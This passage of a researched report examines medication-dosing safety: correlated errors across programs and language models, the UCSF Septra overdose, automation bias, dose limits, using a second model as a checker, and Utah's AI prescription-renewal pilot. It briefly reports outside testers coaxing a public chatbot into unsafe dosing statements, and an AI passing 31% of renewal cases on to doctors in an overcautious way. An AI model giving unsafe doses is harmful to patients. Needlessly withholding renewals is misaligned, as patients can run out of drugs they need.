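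The larger error, at Cedars-Sinai, was found after 18 months, while the smaller one lasted about seven years. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but there is good reason to expect larger errors to be found sooner. Hair loss after a scan is strange enough to investigate. A risk score of 9.5% looks ordinary, and a later heart attack doesn't show that the score was wrong, because about one in ten patients with a correct score of 9.5% will have a heart attack or stroke.

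Exposure also continued for a time after the fault was found. Practices had to stop using the tool. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that the MHRA planned to investigate whether the tool should have stayed active for so long. By June 9, the MHRA had confirmed that TPP had fixed the tool.

### Programs written separately

One possible protection, called N-version programming, is to have several teams each write a version of the same program, then run all the versions and use the majority result. It works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 paper, before Leveson investigated the Therac-25.

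In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

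Six of the programs never failed, and all were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

The students had often misunderstood the same thing. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student dealt with only one of those cases. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several errors that others had made. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the work, and Knight and Leveson replied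 in print that they had never claimed the method was useless, only that it might be less reliable than the theory predicted.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Most of the failing programs had trouble with the same problem, deciding whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is enormous when the points are nearly in a line, although a much smaller circle would contain them.

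Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures, and two good programs can easily outvote a bad one. Voting can't correct a fault that two of the three programs share, and some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

### Different language models, similar mistakes

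A hospital that uses models from different companies may still be exposed to common-cause failure, because different models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options each, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models answering a second set of questions, mostly with nine wrong options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

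Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for a hospital that wants to buy the two best models available, because they are more likely to give the same wrong answers.

The comparison with random choice somewhat exaggerates the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement depends on how attractive each wrong option is. If a question has one tempting wrong answer, people answering independently will pick it too.

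Later measurements mostly agree with Kim and colleagues, though they use different tasks and can't be compared directly:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports how leading models did when they had to judge which of two answers was better. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for models within Google's Gemini family. Between a leading model and a freely downloadable one, it was only 0.07.
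- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model (90.5%). At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority often didn't.
- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). That is more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. With only 17 cases the figure is uncertain, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.
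- *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gives a more hopeful reading of similar numbers. On everyday calculations, the correlations between five models ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, so their failures overlapped only in part and combining them might help.

The closest of these studies to hospital work is about radiology. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), Wind, Nguyen and colleagues gave 200 multiple-choice questions to groups of three models. All three models picked the same wrong answer on 5.9% of the questions. When the models also received passages from a radiology reference site, the figure was 6.5%, or about one more question. Voting did not make the groups more accurate than their best member.

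A calculation shows how much protection a hospital loses. Suppose two models each get 5% of orders wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of orders. With a correlation of 0.42, both would be wrong on

0.0025 + 0.42 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.2%

which is nine times as many. Two models would still be safer than one if staff looked into every disagreement, and the next section returns to using a second model as a checker. None of these studies measured doses, so the correlation for medication orders could be higher or lower than 0.42.

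### Correcting a shared fault

A software maker can at least correct a shared fault everywhere at once, as with the Therac-25's code. TPP replaced the faulty code matching in SystmOne and gave practices reports listing the patients to review first, with their recalculated scores. The health service arranged to trace patients who had moved to practices with other software. A hospital could not produce a similar list of everyone harmed because a nurse pressed a key twice.

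Suppose a hospital hires 50 nurses a year, and each makes a particular mistake once before learning to avoid it. That adds up to 250 errors over five years, and 50 more each year after that. A software fault that harms 200 patients before someone removes it is much worse in its first month, but does less damage over the five years. The comparison depends on how quickly someone notices the fault, and the QRISK2 fault shows that this can take years.

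A language model is harder to correct, because there may be no single line of code to change. When Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini to refuse absurd requests about drugs, it also began refusing some reasonable ones. Updates go to every user, so a bad correction reaches as many people as the original fault.

Staff don't err independently either, because they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same protocols. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes without speaking to each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters, compared with 0.77 for three language models. The correlation may be different among nurses, but any positive correlation makes monthly totals vary more, so a standard deviation of 3.2 errors a month is probably too low for a real ward. The 81 British incidents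 described earlier involved an average of at least 14 children each. But a faulty program can reach every hospital that bought it, whereas a misprinted protocol usually affects only the hospital that printed it.

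## What stops a wrong dose: human checks and built-in limits

Hospitals expect some orders to be wrong, so they put several checks between the order and the patient. These checks can fail together, especially if each person assumes someone else, or a computer, has already caught any error.

### How a boy took 38½ tablets instead of one

In July 2013 Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, was admitted to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital. He was there for a routine colonoscopy, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). He had been taking the antibiotic Septra for years (Telecare Aware, *Weekend Must Read*). In his book *The Digital Doctor*, Robert Wachter, a UCSF professor of medicine, later reconstructed what went wrong.

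According to EyeWorld, the error began because the order screen defaulted to milligrams per kilogram of body weight for children under 40 kg, but the doctor meant milligrams. A double-strength Septra tablet contains 160 mg of trimethoprim, one of its two active ingredients, so an order for 160 mg means one tablet, while 160 mg per kilogram means one tablet for every kilogram the patient weighs, or 38½ tablets for a boy of about 38.5 kg.

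The software displayed an alert, but the doctor had a long list of tasks and more sick children to see, and she took it for another pointless warning. The Digital Doctor's *The Pharmacist* describes how the order then went to Benjamin Chan, the pharmacist who had to approve every order for a child before a nurse could act on it. Chan approved it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) summarizes a talk in which Wachter said that the staff saw the right number and did not notice that the unit was wrong.

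Next, a robot packed the tablets into bar-coded packets. According to a quotation in RxToolKit's *The Evolution of Technology & Human Interaction*, the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because the robot was expensive and supposedly very accurate. The robot did pack exactly what the order specified. *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015) suggests that a pharmacist counting out so many tablets by hand would probably have questioned the number.

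The nurse, Levitt, had doubts. But when she scanned the first packet, the computer showed that the order called for that many pills. She wondered whether Garcia was in a research study, then unwrapped the pills, which filled half a cup, and gave them to him. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016).

| Check | What it compared | Why it failed |
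|---|---|---|
| Dose alert | The order with a normal dose | The doctor thought it was a nuisance alert |
| Pharmacist | The order with the dose he expected | The number was right and the unit was wrong |
| Packing robot | The packets with the order | The order was wrong |
| Bar code scan | The packets with the order | The order was wrong |
| Nurse | The pills with her idea of a normal dose | The scan seemed to answer her doubts |

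The robot and the scanner could not have caught this error, because they treated the order as correct. Their agreement with it looked like confirmation but gave Levitt no evidence that the dose was safe. Wachter said a handwritten order would simply have stated the drug, the number of pills and how often to give them, so this error would have been unlikely on paper.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

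Levitt's reliance on the scan is an example of automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who argue that the bias occurs because people with several things to do pay less attention to the task a machine seems to be handling.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment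 shows that experience gives only partial protection. It doesn't show how often radiologists are misled in practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

The doctor's reaction to the alert is an example of alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many irrelevant ones. PSNet cites override rates as high as 96%. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 alerts, and ten of them point to a real danger. If she dismisses all 1,000, she is right 990 times. She may never learn that she was wrong about the other ten, since most medication errors do no visible harm.

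Overriding an alert can be the right decision. The University of Utah's *Dear Abby PharmD should I second guess AIs every move* (2026) gives the example of a pharmacist who knows that the patient stopped taking the interacting drug three weeks ago. This makes a high override rate hard to interpret. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory points out that a system's reports don't always include why someone overrode an alert or what happened to the patient. Hospitals can look for harmful overrides afterward. In a study summarized in PSNet's *Automated identification of antibiotic overdoses and adverse drug events* (2018), researchers reviewed the antibiotic prescriptions for which doctors had overridden an alert.

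At UCSF, the doctor ignored a correct warning and the nurse accepted a false reassurance, so telling staff to trust the computer more, or less, would not have solved the problem. Making serious alerts look different might have helped. Airlines often grade alerts by importance, but most hospital record systems don't, according to Cheng-Kai Kao, a doctor at the University of Chicago quoted in The Hospitalist.

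### How clinicians respond to faulty AI output

Several recent experiments measured how often clinicians abandon a right answer because an AI system gives them a wrong one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians on 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with citations. CORA is a tool that looks up sources, and in this test it ran on Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model.

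The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician gave up the right answer. The tool was useful overall, but the physicians guarded against CORA's errors much less reliably than their initial answers would suggest.

An AI system can also mislead the people reviewing its work more often than it corrects them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Time pressure didn't make such errors more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

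*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI assistance in which adopting a wrong AI answer caused harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. This rate is low mostly because the AI was rarely wrong. It gave a wrong answer in only 120 observations, and the pathologists harmfully adopted it in about one in ten of those. If the AI had been wrong ten times as often, equally careful pathologists might have made many more errors.

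Explaining the AI's answer to clinicians doesn't necessarily help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Deliberate manipulation may be even harder to notice. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians made harmful decisions 49.4% of the time when researchers had steered the AI's advice towards harm, compared with 2.0% otherwise.

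Studies that only count the errors reviewers report can't measure how many they missed. At Stanford, hospital doctors gave feedback on 100 patient summaries drafted by a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from a model called AMIE. They usually identified these errors when overseeing the model, which suggests that specialists can review effectively in their own field.

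### Whether absurd errors are easier to catch

If reviewers notice absurd errors more easily than plausible ones, a machine that makes strange mistakes could be safer than one that makes ordinary mistakes at the same rate. A trial in a children's emergency department, reported in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), offers some evidence. Researchers analysed discharge documents for 117 children. Doctors prepared 59 in the usual way, and a freely downloadable language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted the other 58 for doctors to edit.

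Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with such small numbers, though a few careless doctors could account for much of it. Reviewers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential.

The trial doesn't directly compare absurd and plausible errors, because an unsupported statement can be plausible. Doctors may notice an addition because it makes them ask where the information came from. A wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces something that was in the notes, so they may not think to check it. Some wrong expansions are absurd too. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o read "FGC" ("fair general condition") as "female genital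 circumcision".

The physicians who used CORA were also less likely to keep their own right answer when CORA's wrong answer seemed well supported. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of the gap. Still, the size of the gap suggests that a tool's citations can make its remaining errors more dangerous.

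An absurd error may get through even when someone notices it. In 2025 an AI tool called Annie wrote a summary for the record of a healthy man in London who had been to hospital with tonsillitis. The summary wrongly listed diabetes and probable heart disease, and gave the source as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". A member of staff spotted problems in the draft but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one, according to Rationals' *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*. The man then received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, and a nurse found the false entry the next day.

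The reviewer in London recognized a strange error but then made a slip, and Levitt noticed a strange dose but thought of an innocent explanation. Absurd errors are probably easier to catch on average, but a hospital shouldn't assume that staff will stop nearly all of them.

### What a review is worth

The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on how many errors there are and what share the reviewer misses:

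errors that get through = error rate × share missed

If a system made 1 error in 1,000 orders, a hospital with 10,000 orders a month would have 10 wrong orders each month. One would get past review if reviewers caught 90% of them, and five would if reviewers caught only half.

Agweyu and colleagues studied how often clinicians acted on potentially harmful AI advice in ordinary care, at 16 clinics in Kenya where they could consult GPT-4o in 2024. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations and found potentially harmful advice in 115. The clinicians followed that advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42, and not at all in 48 (42%). Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. Only six of the 115 cases involved an incorrect or unsafe dose, while 54 involved a recommendation for an inappropriate drug.

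The table applies these catch rates to the same hypothetical system:

| Errors the reviewers stop | Where the figure comes from | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Hypothetical | 1 in 10,000 |
| 82% | Unsupported additions, emergency department | 1 in 5,500 |
| 50% | Hypothetical | 1 in 2,000 |
| 42% | Harmful advice, Kenyan clinics | About 1 in 1,700 |
| 27% | Wrongly expanded abbreviations, emergency department | About 1 in 1,400 |

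The Kenyan figure may overstate how well the clinicians spotted bad advice. They made no changes in response to the model in 62% of all consultations, so in some of the 48 cases they may have ignored the harmful advice only because they ignored all of the model's advice.

A more accurate system can also lead to more harm if people check it less carefully. Suppose a new version makes half as many errors, 1 in 2,000, but staff come to trust it and their catch rate falls from 90% to 50%. Errors then get through at a rate of 1 in 4,000, two and a half times the original rate of 1 in 10,000. To detect this, a hospital has to measure what reviewers miss. Yesil recommends comparing the AI's unedited drafts with the final records, because the number of edits doesn't show how many errors remain.

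A second reviewer helps most if the two work independently. Suppose 1 dose in 1,000 is wrong and each reviewer catches 90% of the errors they see. Two independent reviewers would reduce the error rate to 1 in 100,000. If the second mostly relies on the first and catches only 20% of what the first missed, the rate is 1 in 12,500, barely better than the 1 in 10,000 with one reviewer. Studies of nurses' double-checks suggest that many second checks are closer to this case.

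### Machines that check people

Machines can also check clinicians' work. In *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, Poon and colleagues (2010) observed staff giving about 14,000 doses at a Boston hospital. Excluding mistimed doses, the error rate fell from 11.5% without bar-code scanning to 6.8% with it, and errors that could have harmed a patient fell by about half. Scanning suits this task because the computer only has to compare the drug and the patient with the order.

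Scanning depends on a readable code on the right package. Tolley and colleagues note that someone may have thrown away the original box or put a strip of tablets in the wrong one. The MedEye scanner didn't need a code, but it couldn't check liquids or intravenous drugs. After the ward introduced it, the share of doses given one to two hours early rose from 2.3% to 7.9%, possibly because the screen showed nurses all the doses due over several hours.

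Alerts about drug interactions seem to have a smaller effect. In a study published in September 2026, Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar, of Nanyang Business School in Singapore, analysed about 2.8 million prescriptions by some 1,700 doctors. The alert system warned doctors while they were writing a prescription if a new drug might interact with one the patient already took. It reduced errors by 8.6%, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. Doctors with the most patients benefited most. Doctors also learned from earlier alerts and took more care before any warning appeared, so the benefit may extend beyond the prescriptions they corrected.

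Language models can help with wording tasks. MEDIC, which researchers at Stanford and Amazon described in 2024, turns a doctor's prescription into directions for the patient. The researchers trained it partly on 1,000 expert-annotated examples and added guardrails based on pharmacy rules. In their tests on Amazon Pharmacy data, standard language models made more errors than the pharmacy's existing rule-based methods. Mohsen Bayati, one of the researchers, explained that ordinary training barely penalizes a small change such as "weekly" to "daily".

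Stanford's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* reports that MEDIC reduced near-misses at Amazon Pharmacy by about 33%. Pharmacists were supposed to catch these errors before the directions reached a patient, so the figure measures the work MEDIC saved them and only indirectly the harm it prevented. Other language models made 50% to 400% more errors, including one trained on 1.5 million prescriptions that had scored higher than MEDIC on standard measures of translation accuracy. Those measures count matching words, but a single wrong word can be dangerous.

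Pharmacists can also use a model to help them check prescriptions for errors. JoVE's *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* summarizes a test with 91 prescribing errors across 16 specialties. Pharmacists working with a model were 61% accurate, better than either alone. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists without the model. But they still missed about four errors in ten, so using a model would be a poor reason to remove any later check.

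In the Kenyan clinics, the benefit of the advice depended heavily on whether people acted on it. The panel found safety concerns in the clinicians' initial notes for 547 of the 1,469 consultations. GPT-4o addressed most of the clinical issues in the notes, but its advice reduced the risk in only 118 consultations.

### Hard and soft limits

A dose limit needs no judgement when the order arrives, because someone has made the decision in advance. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 5 mg and the hospital sets a hard limit of 10 mg, which nobody can override:

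| What someone orders | What the hard limit does |
|---|---|
| 50 mg, a tenfold overdose | Blocks it |
| 8 mg instead of 5 mg | Lets it through |
| 0.5 mg, a tenfold underdose | Lets it through, unless there is also a minimum |
| 5 mg for the wrong patient | Lets it through |
| 12 mg for a patient who needs it | Blocks it |

Lowering the hard limit to 7 mg would stop the 8 mg error but also block more patients who need a high dose. A soft limit at 7 mg would not block them, but each unnecessary warning adds to alert fatigue. One solution is to use both, with a hard limit far above any plausible dose and a soft limit closer to the usual dose.

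UCSF had considered blocking doses several times higher than the published maximum but decided against it, according to a passage by Wachter quoted on the blog Slackfeed (2015). A hospital that treats rare diseases has some reason to hesitate, because its patients may need unusual doses. But Garcia's order was for more than 38 times the intended dose, and a hard limit at five times the usual dose would have stopped it while still leaving doctors plenty of freedom.

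Blocking an order can also hurt patients. One trial tested a "nearly hard stop" on doctors who ordered warfarin, which prevents clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Septra), a combination that can cause serious bleeding. The computer blocked the second drug unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both.

A study of nearly 2,000 clinicians compared a nearly hard stop on drug orders with the hospital's existing pharmacist intervention. Penn Medicine reports that doctors did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the nearly hard stop's alerts, so the barrier failed to stop them in about four cases out of ten. *Safer Prescribing Still Elusive*, from The People's Pharmacy, reports that some patients waited up to three days for a drug they needed because the block had interrupted the prescriber. A hard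 limit meant to prevent an overdose can therefore leave a patient without a needed drug, and someone has to be available quickly to deal with exceptions.

### Checking a language model with rules or another model

Before an order from a language model reaches the pharmacy, a fixed program can check it against a table of dose limits, the patient's allergies and known drug interactions. The program's weaknesses differ from the model's, since it applies the same limit however confident the model's explanation sounds, and a user can't change the result by arguing. If the model confabulates a heparin dose ten times too high, a correctly set limit will block it every time.

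A rule can only check for a problem that someone anticipated. The ramipril advice described earlier would pass a maximum-dose check, because stopping a tablet lowers the dose. A normal dose of a drug the patient doesn't need would also pass. Dose limits can't catch omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark. A hospital can write rules for some omissions, such as requiring a blood test with every heparin drip, but it can't list everything a good clinician might think of.

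The program also needs the order's drug, dose, unit and route in separate fields. If the model writes "take one or two as needed", software must first work out what that means, and may get it wrong. The rule-based program tested on painkiller questions couldn't process most of them. An order the program can't process should go to a pharmacist, because passing it through would leave it unchecked.

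The rule should also take its data from a different source than the model does. If both use the same wrong weight from the patient's record, the rule will approve the wrong dose. The Therac-20's interlocks worked because they were physically separate from the software that had failed. For a child's dose, the closest equivalent might be weighing the child again at the bedside.

A second language model can look for errors that nobody wrote a rule for, but its value depends on error overlap. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 orders, and two models each get 5% wrong with a correlation of 0.42 between their errors, as in the previous section. The first model makes 500 errors:

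- In about 276 of those cases the second model is right, so the disagreement gives staff a chance to catch the error.
- In about 224 cases both are wrong, and if they give the same answer, nobody gets a warning.
- In about 276 other cases only the second model is wrong, which produces a false alarm.

Half of these alarms would be real, a much higher proportion than for most drug alerts. But staff would have to investigate more than 500 disagreements, and the second model would give no protection if staff routinely accepted the first model's answer. In the quantity-estimation test, the reported correlation between two answers from the same small model was 0.91. At that correlation, the second answer would be right in only about 43 of the 500 cases. Asking the same model twice is therefore a much weaker check, though it can reveal answers that vary from run to run.

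The second model should also work from the patient's record without seeing the first model's answer or the doctor's theory. Lopez and colleagues found that models often repeated harmful steps that a clinician had suggested, and another model's proposed dose could influence a model similarly. If the hospital wants the second model to comment on the first one's reasoning, it can show that reasoning after the second model has given its own dose.

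## Prescription renewal by AI in Utah, and what its results can show

In most of the earlier studies, a clinician decided whether to act on a language model's proposal. Utah is testing whether a company can remove that check in stages. On January 6, 2026, the state announced that Doctronic, an American health technology company, would use an AI system to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. It was the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

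Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than choosing a dose. A clinician has already picked the drug and the amount, and the AI decides whether the patient should continue them. A tenfold dosing error is therefore unlikely unless the system misreads the old prescription. The more likely serious error is renewing a drug that someone should have stopped or changed. Wrongly refusing a renewal can also do harm, because the patient may run out of the drug.

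### What the system may renew

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The attached list has 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, inhalers, birth control pills and many blood pressure tablets. It also includes riskier drugs, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

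Doctronic's system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances (drugs such as opioids, which the law restricts because people may misuse them). The list of drugs it may renew also excludes injectable drugs, such as insulin and heparin.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks Surescripts, a network that shares records of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent version. It then asks about:

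- how the patient takes the drug, what it is for and whether it is working
- side effects, allergies and symptoms
- other drugs and supplements that might interact with it
- new illnesses, and whether the patient has had the blood tests they should have had

If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must pass the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a different dose, the information conflicts, or the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal.

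The agreement describes a generative AI system made of several parts that work together but doesn't specify which models it uses. The results below therefore apply only to Doctronic's product as it worked in the first months of 2026.

### How the doctors' review shrinks

The agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What licensed doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
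| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The table follows the signed agreement, though the state can amend it in writing. Press accounts give different details. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean far more review. *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, in Fierce Healthcare, describes far less review in the second phase, with doctors checking only 10% of cases.

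The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before moving on, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks. The state would have to judge whether a rate of, say, 91% was good enough.

Utah normally reserves prescription renewal decisions for licensed clinicians. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or for breaking certain telehealth rules, as long as the company follows the agreement. It made a similar promise to clinicians who are named on the renewals but have no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue, and the state can't waive federal law. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

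Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of the visits, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint, so the study did not test the hard part of a renewal, which is noticing that an old treatment no longer suits the patient.

### The first five months

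In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor.

News reports give two figures for how often doctors agreed with the recommended renewals, 91% and 97%, and both are correct. In 91% of cases, the first doctor agreed with the AI's recommendation. In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. The 97% figure includes every case that either doctor approved, according to Fierce Healthcare.

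When the AI passed a case to a doctor, the doctor agreed with that decision 69% of the time and found it overcautious 31% of the time, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Applying these percentages to 100 requests gives roughly the following:

| Outcome | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
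| AI recommended renewal and only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI passed the case on, and the doctor thought it was right to | 19 |
| AI passed the case on, and the doctor thought it was overcautious | 9 |

The 97% is too favorable to the system because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. Suppose two doctors each object to 9% of renewals at random. At least one of them would approve 1 − 0.09 × 0.09 = 99.2% of renewals, but both would approve only 0.91 × 0.91 = 82.8%. The 91% is therefore the better measure of how often a doctor agrees with the AI.

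The objections don't seem to have been random. The second doctor also withheld approval in about a third of the disputed cases, compared with the 9% expected by chance. Some of those renewals were probably doubtful, though the second doctor may also have been more careful with cases that a colleague had questioned.

*Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides that Utah officials prepared for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the renewals were safe. The doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new kidney problem, they might have approved the renewal without knowing about it. They also worked for Doctronic, and they could see the AI's recommendation, which could have made them more likely to agree with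 it (automation bias).

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase one covers 250 patients and was still running about seven months after launch, so the five-month results probably come from a few hundred requests at most. If the results included 200 recommended renewals, 91% agreement would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious incident to the state, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Because doctors were approving every renewal, the lack of reported incidents doesn't show what the AI would have done alone. Voluntary reports also miss most harm from drugs. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, since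 it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

According to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), outside testers got Doctronic's public chatbot to make unsafe statements about dosing. The company replied that the Utah pilot runs on a separate, better-protected system.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked the state on April 20 to suspend the program immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They objected that the state had told them about the agreement only after the system was in use. They also argued that each renewal requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, so renewals are not routine paperwork. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could stay on an outdated treatment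 for years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. This answers the objection for phase one, but the board's concern applies mainly to the later phases, when the doctor reviews renewals afterward or not at all. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

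Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarizes a medical journal commentary noting that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other health problems. An AI system could handle every renewal correctly and still leave a patient's new illness undiagnosed because the patient had no reason to visit, and error rates wouldn't reveal this. The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board in June, asking it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

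### Whether the AI needs the patient's medical record

Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have supplied, but it doesn't reliably show recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a doctor's note to stop a drug. In a memorandum of May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's full record, and compared three options.

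The strictest option would have let the AI renew a drug only if Doctronic obtained the record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. Under the second option, which the office chose, Doctronic would recommend one of these steps on the patient's first or second visit and write down the reason if the patient declined. The third option was to change nothing.

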